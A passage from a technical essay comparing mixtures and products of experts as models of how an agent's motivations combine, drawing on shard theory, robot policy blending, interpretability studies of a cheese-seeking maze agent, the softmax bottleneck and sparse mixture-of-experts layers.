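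In one test, a point had to reach the centre of a moving box, but a policy that headed for the target got stuck against the outside. The researchers added pairs of experts that pushed the point sideways in opposite directions. In RMPflow, an established method that does not plan its weights, these pushes cancelled out, so the point never reached the target, though it never hit the box. A planner that changed the weights could favour one side and take the point around the box. It succeeded every time without a collision when it planned 75 steps ahead, but only 7% of the time when it planned 25 steps ahead.

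This is closer to a conflict between motives, and it shows how a context-weighted product can avoid a deadlock that equal weights would cause. However, the planner scored every set of weights by a single measure of success. An agent whose motivations define success differently might have no such measure. Better weights also did little for safety in a second test, a maze with moving obstacles. The planner reached the goal in 86% of runs, against 77% for RMPflow, but avoided collisions in 87%, against 89% for RMPflow.

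*Hierarchical Policy Blending As Optimal Transport* (2022) extends the method to several controllers that share one robot, where each controller may control only some of the joints. Each expert has a separate exponent for each controller, so it could influence one controller strongly and another weakly.

These gates are engineering choices, and Rossi, Centorrino and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Policy Composition from Free Energy Minimization*, ask what a gate should optimise. They start from a reference model that describes how the agent should act and what should happen as a result. The best weights minimise the KL divergence of the agent's actual behaviour from this model, minus ε times the entropy of the weights, where ε is a positive number that sets how much the gate prefers even weights. The solution is a softmax gate in which expert m's score is

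$$x_m = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \sum_a f_m(a)\,\big[\log \pi(a) + c(a)\big]$$

Here c(a) is the cost of an action, which is higher if the action or its consequences fit the reference model poorly. An expert gains weight if it favours actions with low c(a) that the combined policy π rarely chooses. Because π depends on the weights, the equation has to be solved by repeated adjustment. Rossi and colleagues design a model neural circuit that does this.

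However, they assume that the agent adds probabilities, so even the best gate has the limits of a mixture. In the earlier example, thirst gives grabbing, asking and staying away probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and caution gives them 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. Suppose grabbing costs 5, asking costs nothing and staying away costs 1. With ε at one, thirst gets 14% of the weight, and the child grabs the glass 12% of the time and stays away 69% of the time. Asking has the lowest cost, but its probability is 19% in every mixture of these two experts, because both give it 0.19.

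Rossi and colleagues report that their model reproduces the flocking of simulated birds and matches or outperforms established models of how people choose between uncertain rewards. These results support gating as a description of such behaviour, but they do not show that people add probabilities, because the study did not test a version of the model that multiplies them.

### A veto that depends on the context

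A context-weighted product can gradually switch off a soft veto. If caution alone favours asking over grabbing by some ratio, the gate raises that ratio to the power of caution's weight. At a weight of 0.1, odds of a million to one shrink to about four to one. The next table keeps thirst's weight at one and varies caution's, using the same two distributions as above.

| Caution's exponent | Grab | Ask | Stay away |
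|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.7% | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 46.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 69.3% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 51.4% | 48.0% |

A gate can remove a hard veto but can't weaken it, because the veto survives any positive exponent and disappears only when the exponent is exactly zero.

The context can also control a hard veto through the expert's own distribution. Urain and colleagues do this with a robot that has to avoid obstacles. Let d be the distance to an obstacle, u the robot's speed towards it, and a the robot's acceleration towards it. With positive constants α, β and γ, the expert's unnormalised log-probability is

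$$E(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u < 0 \text{ or } d > \gamma \\ -\infty & \text{if the obstacle is near, } u \ge 0 \text{ and } a > -\alpha u - \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the obstacle is far away or the robot is moving away from it, the expert gives every acceleration the same probability, so it has no effect on the product. When the robot is close and approaching, the expert gives zero probability to any acceleration that doesn't brake the robot hard enough. If α is 2 per second and β is 0.1 metres per second squared, a robot approaching at half a metre per second has to brake at 1.1 metres per second squared or more. Urain and colleagues require all the exponents to be positive, so the excluded accelerations keep zero probability whatever the weights.

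Hansel and colleagues also wanted to prevent any expert from being switched off, so they draw the exponents from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. But their experts are Gaussian and have only soft vetoes, so a tiny exponent can still make an expert's opposition negligible.

Training can weaken a veto too. When Peng and colleagues train a new gate on frozen experts, only the reward for the new task determines the weights. If a child's gate were trained on a reward for getting juice, with no penalty for burns, training would tend to lower caution's exponent wherever caution kept the child from the glass. Caution's distribution would stay the same, but it would have less and less effect on what the child did.

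Freezing the experts therefore preserves their vetoes only if something also limits the gate. One way is to fix caution's exponent at one and let the gate set only the others. If thirst's exponent could then vary between zero and one, the child in the table's example would grab the glass at most about 15% of the time. But the caution expert would need its own input about whether the stove is hot, because the gate could no longer lower caution's exponent when the expert wrongly vetoes reaching over a cold stove.

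## What shard theory says about how shards combine

In shard theory, training produces both the shards and whatever combines them, whereas engineers who combine policies can choose the rule and decide how much freedom a gate has. Pope and Turner describe a planner that receives bids from shards, but they don't specify what form a bid takes, how much each shard's bid counts, or how the planner gets from several bids to one action. Any formula for these steps is an addition to their theory, but some formulas are more consistent than others with four claims they make.

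### Four claims about bidding

According to Pope and Turner, a shard is most active in situations similar to those where rewards strengthened it. A gated mixture and a context-weighted product can both represent this, because their gates give a shard more weight in some contexts than in others. A plain product has no gate, so it can represent this only if each shard scores every option equally outside its usual contexts, as a juice-shard might in a garden with no juice.

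Pope and Turner also describe several shards as bidding at once. In a product, all the active shards affect every choice, whereas in a mixture several shards can have weight at once but only one determines any given choice. A product could lead a baby to keep turning between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice, although this behaviour may seem to fit a mixture better. It could happen if the bottle left the baby's view, and the juice-shard became less active, whenever the baby turned to the adult.

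A shard can bid against a plan as well as for one, whereas in a mixture it could only withhold its support. Pope and Turner use bidding against plans to explain why people don't generally want to wirehead (stimulate their own reward centres directly). The juice-shard exists because juice led to reward, but it favours plans that the agent expects to end in juice. Wireheading brings no juice, so the juice-shard bids against it.

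This example is weaker evidence for a product than it may seem, because if no shard favours wireheading, a mixture makes it just as unlikely. The two rules give different results when a shard does favour it. Suppose an agent with ten equally weighted shards has to decide whether to wirehead. One shard, which favours intense pleasure, gives wireheading a probability of 90%, and the other nine give it 0.1% each. The mixture gives it 9.1%, while the weighted product gives it 0.25%. If the agent faces the same choice 20 times, the chance that it wireheads at least once is 85% under the mixture and 5% under the product. An agent that reliably refuses despite having such a shard is therefore unlikely to be a mixture, unless its gate keeps that shard's weight very low.

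The last claim is that the planner has to integrate several conflicting shards and still produce a coherent plan. Pope and Turner write: "Somehow, the plan has to be coherent." A mixture that draws one shard and follows its plan to the end will act coherently, but the plan will reflect only that shard. A product favours plans that every active shard finds acceptable, which is closer to integration. This requires the shards to judge whole plans rather than single movements. The weights also have to stay fairly steady, or the agent may abandon a plan halfway.

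| Claim | Gated mixture | Plain product | Context-weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards are most active where rewards strengthened them | Yes, through the gate | Only if shards abstain elsewhere | Yes, through the exponents |
| Several shards bid at once | Partly, since one shard determines each choice | Yes | Yes |
| A shard can bid against a plan | No | Yes | Yes, if its exponent is above zero |
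| The planner integrates conflicting shards into one plan | No, each plan reflects one shard | Yes, if shards judge whole plans | Yes, if shards judge whole plans and the weights are steady |

The context-weighted product fits shard theory best, but the theory is informal, and its wording can't establish that the product is the right model. Bidding is only a metaphor, and Pope and Turner are tentative about opposition, describing the juice-shard as "perhaps bidding against plans without juice consumption". CHAI's summary calls values "contextually activated influences on decision-making". An influence can be partial, which suits a product, but a shard that is sampled some of the time in a mixture also has an influence.

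### When circumstances put one value in control

Some of Pope and Turner's examples suggest that the situation determines which value controls a person's behavior. Most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined an expensive pair of shoes, but few donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that the rewards behind people's concern for children mostly came from face-to-face encounters, so a child in view activates that concern much more strongly than a distant one.

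Shard theory explains Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in a similar way. Participants who would normally refuse to hurt a stranger gave what they believed were painful electric shocks when an experimenter in the room told them to continue. The laboratory and the experimenter's authority resemble situations in which people have often been rewarded for obeying. Internal states such as hunger can have a comparable effect. Someone who hardly notices a bakery after lunch may think of little else when walking past it before lunch.

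A gated mixture describes these cases simply, with a gate that gives obedience most of the weight in the laboratory and compassion most of it beside the pond. But a context-weighted product would predict much the same behaviour. The two rules nearly agree when one motivation has almost all the weight, unless another motivation opposes an action extremely strongly. The examples are therefore good evidence that weights depend on context, but not that the agent adds probabilities.

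Milgram's experiments also suggest that both motivations were active together. Many participants sweated, trembled and protested while they continued to give shocks. A mixture could also explain this, because an expert with little weight could still affect a person's feelings without affecting the choice. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, several participants secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered, which is stronger evidence against a mixture. If obedience alone favours the full shock and compassion alone favours stopping, a weak shock is the kind of compromise a product tends to produce. It could also come from a third motivation that favours a weak shock by itself, such as a wish to avoid an argument.

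Some animals seem to have a mechanism that gives one behaviour control at a time. In the lamprey, an eel-like fish, separate brain regions control behaviours such as tracking prey, fleeing and holding on to a rock. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, with a strength that depends on how valuable the behaviour is in the current situation. The striatum's circuits hold back all the behaviours by default and release only the one with the strongest signal.

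This resembles a gate that gives one expert all the weight. A lamprey needs such a gate because it can't flee and hold on to a rock at the same time. But the gate selects among behaviours, and several motivations could already have contributed to the strength of each behaviour's signal. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, which *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* discusses as a possible inspiration for shard theory. The basal ganglia appear to have one set of pathways that excites particular actions and another that inhibits them. Inhibition lets the brain count something against an action, which the experts in a mixture can't do.

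### Reflexes and plans

The answer may also differ from shard to shard. A commenter on *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* distinguishes two ways a shard can bid. A reflexive shard bids directly for an output, as when the sight of a lollipop makes a child lick it. Other shards bid for control of a local optimiser, a part of the agent that searches for a good plan. The optimiser then carries out whatever plan scores best according to the competing shards.

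The second half of this description combines a mixture with a product. If shards compete for control of the optimiser, the winner decides what the optimiser searches for, as in a mixture. But if the optimiser looks for the plan that scores best according to several shards, it has to combine their scores. Adding the scores and applying a softmax gives a product, and always choosing the plan with the highest total is the limit as the softmax temperature approaches zero.

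Whether a shard rates movements or plans can matter as much as the rule for combining shards. Suppose the child beside the stove can reach for the glass, turn the stove off or step back. If the thirst shard rates only the next movement, it is unlikely to rate turning the knob highly, because no juice follows directly. If it rates whole plans, it can give a high rating to turning the stove off and then taking the glass. The table multiplies invented probabilities for both cases, keeping the caution shard's probabilities the same.

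| First movement | Thirst judges movements | Thirst judges plans | Caution | Product, movements | Product, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the glass | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 15% | 2% |
| Turn off the stove | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 42% | 87% |
| Step back | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 43% | 11% |

When thirst scores movements, the child is slightly more likely to give up the juice than to make it safe to reach. When it scores plans instead, the child turns off the stove 87% of the time, compared with 44.5% under an equal mixture over the same plans.

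A reflexive shard can veto only what it detects at the moment. Someone with a fear of spiders can book therapy that will remove the fear, and the fear may not stop them, because no spider is in sight. A shard that judges plans can bid against a plan that it predicts would eliminate it. For example, someone who likes being sarcastic may resist advice to become gentler.

Shards that evaluate plans can also change which other shards become active. A health shard might steer a person away from a sweet shop, so that the sweets shard never becomes active. The health shard then doesn't have to outweigh the sweets shard, whatever rule would have combined the two inside the shop. And since the person eats fewer sweets, rewards strengthen the sweets shard less often, so it gradually loses influence.

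Planning itself may use both rules at different stages. Pope's distinction between values that bias which plans occur to someone and values that rank them suggests a model with two steps. First, shards propose plans, and a plan becomes a candidate if any one shard brings it to mind. Then all the active shards score the candidates. Let $q_m(p)$ be the probability that shard m proposes plan p, $g_m$ its share of the proposals, and $f_m(p)$ the probability with which it would choose the plan by itself. If the planner compares very many candidates and chooses among them by a context-weighted product, the result is

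$$\pi(p) \propto \Big(\sum_m g_m q_m(p)\Big) \prod_m f_m(p)^{w_m}$$

The first factor is a mixture and the second is a product. One shard can still veto a plan, however often another proposes it. But a plan that no shard proposes can't be chosen either, however well every shard would have rated it.

Pope and Turner don't give this formula, but it predicts that how often an agent compromises can depend on how many plans it considers, which neither rule predicts alone. In the earlier case, thirst and caution each give asking an adult a probability of 0.19 and favour opposite actions at 0.80. If each also proposes plans with these probabilities, a child who considers only one candidate asks 19% of the time, as in a mixture, because the planner has nothing to compare. With two candidates the child asks 29% of the time, and with very many the figure approaches 51%. A child with time to think would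 therefore compromise more often than a hurried one, whose behaviour would be closer to a mixture. Shards could also affect this, since they may bid for the agent to spend more or less time thinking about an action.

According to *Shard Theory*, large networks may also contain shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which might explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and the way moral reflection changes people's values. Two shards could agree to compromise, as in a product, or to take turns, which would look more like a mixture. In either case the agreement would explain the behaviour, and the same shards might reach a different agreement next time.

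### A softmax over actions or over shards

Beren Millidge's *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* gives the most concrete account of how shards might compete inside a network. In this account, the circuits behind different behaviours compete through a normalising function such as a softmax. Millidge doesn't say whether the softmax normalises scores for shards, which would make it the gate of a mixture of experts, or scores for actions, which would give a product of experts if those scores were the sum of the shards' logits.

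A softmax over shards and a softmax over actions give the same probabilities if each shard supports a single, different action, because each action's logit is then the strength of its one shard. They differ when two shards support the same action. Suppose a child can only grab or ask. Thirst supports grabbing with a strength of 2, while caution and politeness each support asking with a strength of 1.5. In a softmax over shards, the strengths are exponentiated separately, giving 7.39 for grabbing and 4.48 + 4.48 = 8.96 for asking, so the child asks 55% of the time. In a softmax over actions, the strengths behind asking are added first, giving it a logit of 3 against 2 for grabbing, so the child asks 73% of the time.

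Millidge describes the circuits as competing "to be the one to shape behaviour", which suggests that one shard wins. But he also places shards in the network's "output space", where they favour particular series of actions, which suggests that the actions compete.

Pope and Turner's followers talk of coalitions of shards, but Millidge is not sure how these could arise. He guesses that the early parts of one shard's circuit might activate another's, so that both become active together and perhaps eventually merge. His difficulty also suggests that he has a softmax over shards in mind. Coalitions are hard to explain under that softmax, because one shard can gain weight only if others lose it. With a softmax over actions, caution and politeness form a coalition whenever they add to the same action's logit, even if they are not connected to each other.

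The two arrangements also differ in what happens to a shard that stops growing. Some shard theorists expect the more agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in many contexts, to take over from simpler ones in the long run. Suppose an agentic shard and a simpler one start with equal scores in a softmax over shards, and the agentic shard's score then rises by 5 while the simpler one's stays the same. The simpler shard's share of control falls from 50% to 0.7%. In a softmax over actions, the simpler shard would still multiply the odds between two actions by the same factor as before. A stronger rival could outweigh it in a conflict, but where the rival favored neither action, the simpler shard would have as much influence as before.

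A network with an ordinary softmax policy applies a softmax over actions at its output. It could also have a second softmax, or something that works like one, earlier in the network. The final softmax could then act on logits that a single winning circuit had already determined.

### Whether shards are more than fragments of a policy

All of these readings assume that an agent has shards to combine. A common objection is that almost any policy can be divided into fragments, so such a division tells us nothing about the agent. Even a perfectly rational agent with a single utility function acts differently in different situations, and one could call each of these habits a shard. The result by Lee and colleagues makes the objection precise for products, since almost any policy can be written as a product of experts that the modeller has largely chosen.

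Critics who make this point may accept that the mind contains many learned pieces of cognition, but they doubt that the pieces care about different things, as the names "juice-shard" and "friendship-shard" imply. For example, someone who learns a method of mathematical proof acquires a procedure that becomes active in certain contexts, but it isn't obvious that this procedure values anything.

Some versions of shard theory define shards even less precisely. In one, reinforcement learning produces something like a continuous range of possible internal agents, each with slightly different values, and a shard is a region where many of them lie close together. The number of shards would then depend on how finely a researcher divided the range.

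Shard theorists can reply that not every way of dividing a policy yields shards. A shard has to come from past reinforcement, so its history should predict where it is active. For example, an agent that was often rewarded for reaching cheese near a corner should seek cheese more strongly in places that resemble that corner. Shard theorists also expect that researchers can alter one shard, or one of its subshards, while leaving the others largely unchanged. A division of the policy into arbitrary habits would usually fail both tests.

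Counting a model's free numbers shows why these restrictions are needed. Suppose a modeller observes an agent in 100 situations with five actions each, and explains its behaviour with two fixed experts whose exponents change from one situation to the next. Each situation supplies four independent action frequencies, for a total of 400. The model has 208 free numbers, four for each expert and two exponents for each situation, so it can fail to fit the data. With only two actions, however, there are 100 frequencies and 202 free numbers, so the model can fit almost anything unless something other than the behaviour, such as the agent's training history, determines the exponents.

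### Where cheese influences a trained agent

Researchers can test the claim about history on the maze-solving network that looks for cheese. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Peli and Alex studied what determines where it goes.

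They generated 10,000 runs in random mazes and kept the 5,239 that contained a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. A logistic regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was short, when the path from the decision square to the cheese took few steps, and perhaps when the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was short.

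This is roughly what shard theory predicts, because in training the cheese was usually near both the corner and the decision square. The effects also changed fairly smoothly with distance, with no abrupt cutoff. Peli and Alex suggest describing the network's decisions as "coalitions between heuristic submodules whose voting-power varies based on context".

The importance of straight-line distance is evidence against a simple alternative, in which the agent values the cheese and the corner at fixed amounts and cares less about rewards the longer they take to reach. Such an agent would consider only the number of steps to each. But Peli and Alex accept that a more complex utility function might still predict the behaviour. For example, the agent might receive some value on every turn for being near the corner, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game.

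Peli and Alex also describe limits to their statistics. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. The evidence that the number of steps matters is stronger, because Peli and Alex also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the route to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became less likely to head for the cheese.

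A logistic regression may look like evidence for a product, since it adds the influence of each distance to the log-odds. But a mixture can take the same form here. Suppose a cheese-shard always chooses the route to the cheese, a corner-shard always chooses the other route, and the gate gives them scores of $x_c$ and $x_k$. The probability of choosing the cheese is then

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_c - x_k)}}$$

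In a context-weighted product, each shard favours its own route by some log-odds, $L_c$ or $L_k$, and the difference $w_c L_c - w_k L_k$ replaces $x_c - x_k$. The two rules give the same predictions when these differences are equal. A decision square has only two routes, so there is no compromise route that could distinguish the rules.

A later study tested how far the cheese's influence extends in mazes of 15 by 15 squares with no inner walls, by comparing the direction the network favoured at each position with and without cheese. Cheese in a corner or near the centre strongly changed the favoured directions nearby but had almost no effect on distant squares. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when the mouse was near the edges or other corners, and its movements in the middle of the maze looked arbitrary.

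The network represented cheese internally even when the cheese was far away. The researcher tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes detected whether the maze contained cheese almost perfectly at nearly every layer tested, and with 90% accuracy at the layer that produces the action scores. In the earliest part of the network, the probes needed more than 100 activations to do this, but a few layers later a single activation was enough.

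The cheese's effect on the network's later layers depended on how far away the mouse was. The researcher fixed the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and measured how much the network's activity differed from its activity without cheese. In the later layers, the difference was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had fallen sharply by about four diagonal squares away. This matched the area in which the cheese changed the mouse's direction.

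These results fit a cheese-shard whose weight depends on distance, but they also fit other arrangements. When the cheese is far away, a gate might reduce the shard's weight, or the shard itself might favour no move. The measurements are also correlational. Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, and the researcher did not alter the network's representation of distance to see whether the mouse's behaviour changed. All the results come from one network in mazes unlike those it was trained on. Critics of the earlier maze work add that the conflict may be an artefact of where the cheese was in training, since an agent trained with cheese placed anywhere in the maze would nearly always go to it.

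An open maze could still help to distinguish the rules, because it allows compromises. Suppose the corner is up and to the right of the mouse, and the cheese is up and to the left. Suppose also that the corner-shard assigns a probability of 0.45 each to moving up and moving right, 0.04 to moving left, and 0.03 to each of the other two actions, while the cheese-shard does the same with left and right swapped. Any mixture of the two moves up 45% of the time, but a plain product does so 84% of the time. In practice, it would be hard to measure each shard alone, because the cheese is easy to remove but every maze has a top-right corner.

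### Shards as directions of parameter change

Researchers could look for a network's shards in the record of its training instead of guessing what they are. One proposal is to group the parameter changes that reinforcement learning makes. One training step may belong to several groups, since one reward can strengthen more than one motivation.

The grouping would use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each input by adding up a few of them. The inputs would be changes to the parameters, so each direction would describe a way in which training tends to alter the network. A shard would be one of these directions, and the reinforcement events behind it would be the training steps whose parameter changes are rebuilt using it. Both parts of Pope and Turner's definition would then correspond to something measurable.

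Storing enough parameter changes for this method takes an enormous amount of memory, because each change contains as many numbers as the network has parameters. The autoencoder could become too large to train for the same reason. Researchers could study only part of the network, keep only recent changes, or use a compressed form of autoencoder. It may also be impossible to rebuild each change well from a short list of directions. However, reinforcement learning seems to alter only a small part of a language model after its initial training, which gives some reason for optimism.

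This definition has a consequence for how shards combine, at least when the changes are small. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before reinforcement learning, $d_i$ the direction for shard i, and $c_i$ how far training moved the network in that direction. By a first-order approximation, the logit of action a in context x becomes

$$z_a(x;\, \theta_0 + \textstyle\sum_i c_i d_i) \approx z_a(x;\, \theta_0) + \sum_i c_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla_\theta z_a(x;\, \theta_0)$$

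where the gradient $\nabla_\theta z_a$ measures how sensitive the logit is to each parameter. Every shard adds its own term to the logits, so the trained policy is a product of experts, with the original network as one of them. The terms also depend on the context. Where a direction changes all the logits equally or not at all, that shard abstains. No separate gate is needed to make shards contextual in this way.

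The approximation fails when the changes are large, because the effect of one direction then depends on how far training has moved the network along the others. For instance, one change could strengthen a circuit that switches another circuit off, so that the first would gate the second. The approximation would also hold for any other way of dividing the total change into directions, including an arbitrary one. So to show that the directions are shards, researchers would still have to remove them one at a time and check that each removal weakens a recognisable motivation in the contexts that its training history predicts.

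## What a neural network adds and what it selects

Even after extensive training, an ordinary network still adds up its parts' contributions to the logits and then applies a single softmax. This seems to favour products in general, although a network can select among its parts before adding their contributions and, with enough layers, can also imitate a mixture.

### Adding before the softmax

Most networks that choose among actions or words end with a linear layer. The earlier layers produce a vector $h$, and the linear layer holds a vector $w_a$ for each action. The logit of action a is the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. If $h$ is the sum of vectors $h_m$ from several components, the logit is also a sum:

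$$z(a) = w_a \cdot \sum_m h_m = \sum_m z_m(a), \qquad z_m(a) = w_a \cdot h_m$$

If component m supplied the logits alone, the softmax would give action a a probability of $f_m(a) = e^{z_m(a)}/Z_m$, where $Z_m$ is that component's normaliser. With all the components together, the policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\prod_m e^{z_m(a)}}{\sum_b \prod_m e^{z_m(b)}} = \frac{\prod_m Z_m f_m(a)}{\sum_b \prod_m Z_m f_m(b)} = \frac{\prod_m f_m(a)}{\sum_b \prod_m f_m(b)}$$

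The normalisers $Z_m$ don't depend on the action, so they cancel, and what remains is Hinton's product of experts.

Suppose one component adds 3 to the logit of grabbing the glass, 1 to asking and 0 to staying away, while another adds −2, 2 and 1. Alone, the first component would make the child grab 84% of the time, and the second would make the child ask 72% of the time. The summed logits are 1, 3 and 1, so the child asks 79% of the time. Multiplying the two separate distributions and rescaling gives the same figure.

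Transformers fit this description well. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the final logits are computed from that total. Most transformers first rescale the total to a standard size. This divides every component's logits by the same number, which gives all the experts a shared exponent. Lee and colleagues point out that their theory of weighted products therefore applies to any network that ends in a linear layer and a softmax, as most networks in use do.

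As with the earlier ways of decomposing a policy, the algebra holds even if a researcher divides the vector at random, so it doesn't show that any of the parts is a motivation.

### Switching a part off

The components interact before the final sum. Many networks use a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a unit for caution computes max(0, 4s − 3t), where s is the apparent heat of the stove and t is the strength of the child's thirst. The network subtracts the result from the logit of grabbing. If s is 1 and the child isn't thirsty, the unit divides the odds of grabbing by 55. If t rises to 1, it divides them by only 2.7. If t rises to 1.5, the unit outputs zero and caution has no effect.

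The last step still adds logits, so the policy is formally still a product. But thirst switched caution off in an earlier layer, which made caution's distribution uniform. If such switches leave only one motivation active at a time, the agent will behave like a mixture whose gate puts all its weight on one expert.

A network can even reproduce a mixture exactly. If its earlier layers compute the averaged probabilities and pass on their logarithms as logits, the softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) shows how a transformer could do something similar when its prompt contains worked examples of several tasks. In its seven-layer construction, the network carries out every task it knows on each example's question and compares the results with the answer in the prompt. It marks the task that matches, averages the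 marks over the examples, and uses these averages to weight the tasks' predictions for a new question. If three quarters of the examples are additions, addition gets three quarters of the weight. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

### Averaging after the softmax

How many numbers the final vector contains limits how well one softmax can imitate mixtures across many contexts. In an extreme case, the vector is a single number h, and the logits of grabbing, asking and staying away are h, 0 and −h. The quantity R from the earlier test is the probability of grabbing times that of staying away, divided by the square of the probability of asking. For this network, R is always 1. An equal mixture of the policies for h = 2 and h = −2 has an R of about 14, so the network can't produce that mixture for any h. A vector of two numbers would remove the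 problem for three actions, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) worked out the general limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The log-probabilities of every token in every context form a table, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. If the final vector has d entries, the table of the network's logits has a rank of at most d. After softmax, the log-probabilities are the logits minus one constant per row, which raises the rank by at most one. So if the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the network must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context.

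At the time, d was usually a few hundred, while a vocabulary could have 100,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues could not measure the true rank, but they suspected it was high because the likely next word depends on context in many ways. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in an article about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history.

Their remedy, the mixture of softmaxes, averages probabilities. For context c, the network computes several vectors $h_k$ and a gate weight $g_k$ for each. The probability of token x is

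$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_k g_k(c)\, \frac{e^{h_k(c) \cdot w_x}}{\sum_{x'} e^{h_k(c) \cdot w_{x'}}}$$

Taking the logarithm of this sum no longer gives a dot product with a single vector, so the limit on the rank disappears.

Yang and colleagues also tested a "mixture of contexts", which has the same gate and vectors but averages the vectors before a single softmax. Despite its name, this is a context-weighted product, because

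$$e^{\left(\sum_k g_k h_k\right) \cdot w_x} = \prod_k \left(e^{h_k \cdot w_x}\right)^{g_k}$$

The experiment is therefore a fairly direct comparison of the two rules with the same kinds of parts. The table gives the perplexity of each method on two collections of text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the actual next words, so lower is better. The ranks are for the first collection, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

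| Output | Rank | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 58.95 | 65.40 |
| Mixture of contexts (a product) | 280 | 57.55 | 65.98 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 55.97 | 63.33 |

On a much larger collection, with about the same number of parameters, the mixture of softmaxes lowered perplexity from 42.8 to 37.1. On Penn Treebank, rank and accuracy rose with the number of softmaxes up to 15, but 20 softmaxes did slightly worse. Training usually took two to three times as long.

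So averaging probabilities predicted text better than averaging vectors, but the advantage seems to have come from the higher rank rather than from any need for separate experts. When Yang and colleagues predicted single characters instead of words, so that the final vector was large enough for the number of options, the mixture of softmaxes did not improve predictions. Their models were also small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Large language models now have final vectors with thousands of entries, which makes the bottleneck less severe, and they generally use one softmax.

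### Inside a sparse mixture-of-experts layer

Many of today's largest language models contain layers that engineers call mixtures of experts. Each such layer replaces one sub-network of an ordinary transformer with many parallel ones, typically 8 to 128, and uses only a few of them for each token. This saves computation, since a model may use as little as 2% of its parameters on a given input.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard calculation. The token arrives as a vector x. The router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router then keeps only the k experts with the highest weights. If k is two, the third and fourth experts compute nothing, and the output of the layer is

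$$y = 0.64\, E_1(x) + 0.24\, E_2(x)$$

where $E_1(x)$ and $E_2(x)$ are the vectors that the two chosen experts produce. In this version the weights of the chosen experts keep their original values, so here they add up to 0.88 rather than one. The layer adds y to the residual stream, and the next layer takes over.

A mixture-of-experts layer takes a weighted sum of its experts' activations, the numbers inside the network, and the model produces probabilities only once, at the end. No individual expert produces a distribution over actions or words. A model called a mixture of experts therefore isn't necessarily a mixture in the sense of Jacobs and colleagues' 1991 method, where each expert supplies a complete answer. Yang and colleagues made this point about an early sparse layer by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, classing it as a mixture of contexts.

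The difference is clearest if the sparse layer is the last one before the logits. Expert i then adds $g_i\, w_a \cdot E_i(x)$ to the logit of action a, where $g_i$ is the expert's weight. The experts therefore combine as a context-weighted product, with exponents of 0.64 and 0.24 for the chosen experts and zero for the rest. A chosen expert can count against an action by lowering its logit, which no expert in a true mixture can do. An expert that the router leaves out has no influence, however strongly it would have opposed the action.

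Sparse layers earlier in the network fit neither rule exactly, because later layers transform their outputs nonlinearly. The router also selects experts again for every token in every sparse layer, so one sentence involves many selections, unlike a motivation that takes control and keeps it for a while. Lasy and colleagues find that a single expert usually responds to many unrelated features.

### Text by many authors

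The best reason to expect mixtures in language models comes from their training data rather than their architecture. Developers first train these models to predict text by millions of people, and each text usually has one author. If $P_j$ is author j's distribution over the next token, the best prediction after the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \sum_j P(j \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\, P_j(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

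This is a gated mixture. The gate weight for author j is the probability that j wrote the text so far. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to how common the author is times how likely that author was to write those tokens. Training rewards a model for giving high log-probability to real text, and no other way of combining the authors does better on average.

Suppose a training set contains two-word diary entries about the glass, half written by a daring author and half by a cautious one. The daring author's first word is "Reached" 90% of the time and "Waited" 10%, and the second is "happily" 90% of the time and "nervously" 10%. The cautious author's percentages are reversed. Each author chooses the two words independently.

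| Entry | Daring author | Cautious author | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached happily | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| Reached nervously | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Waited happily | 9% | 9% | 9% |
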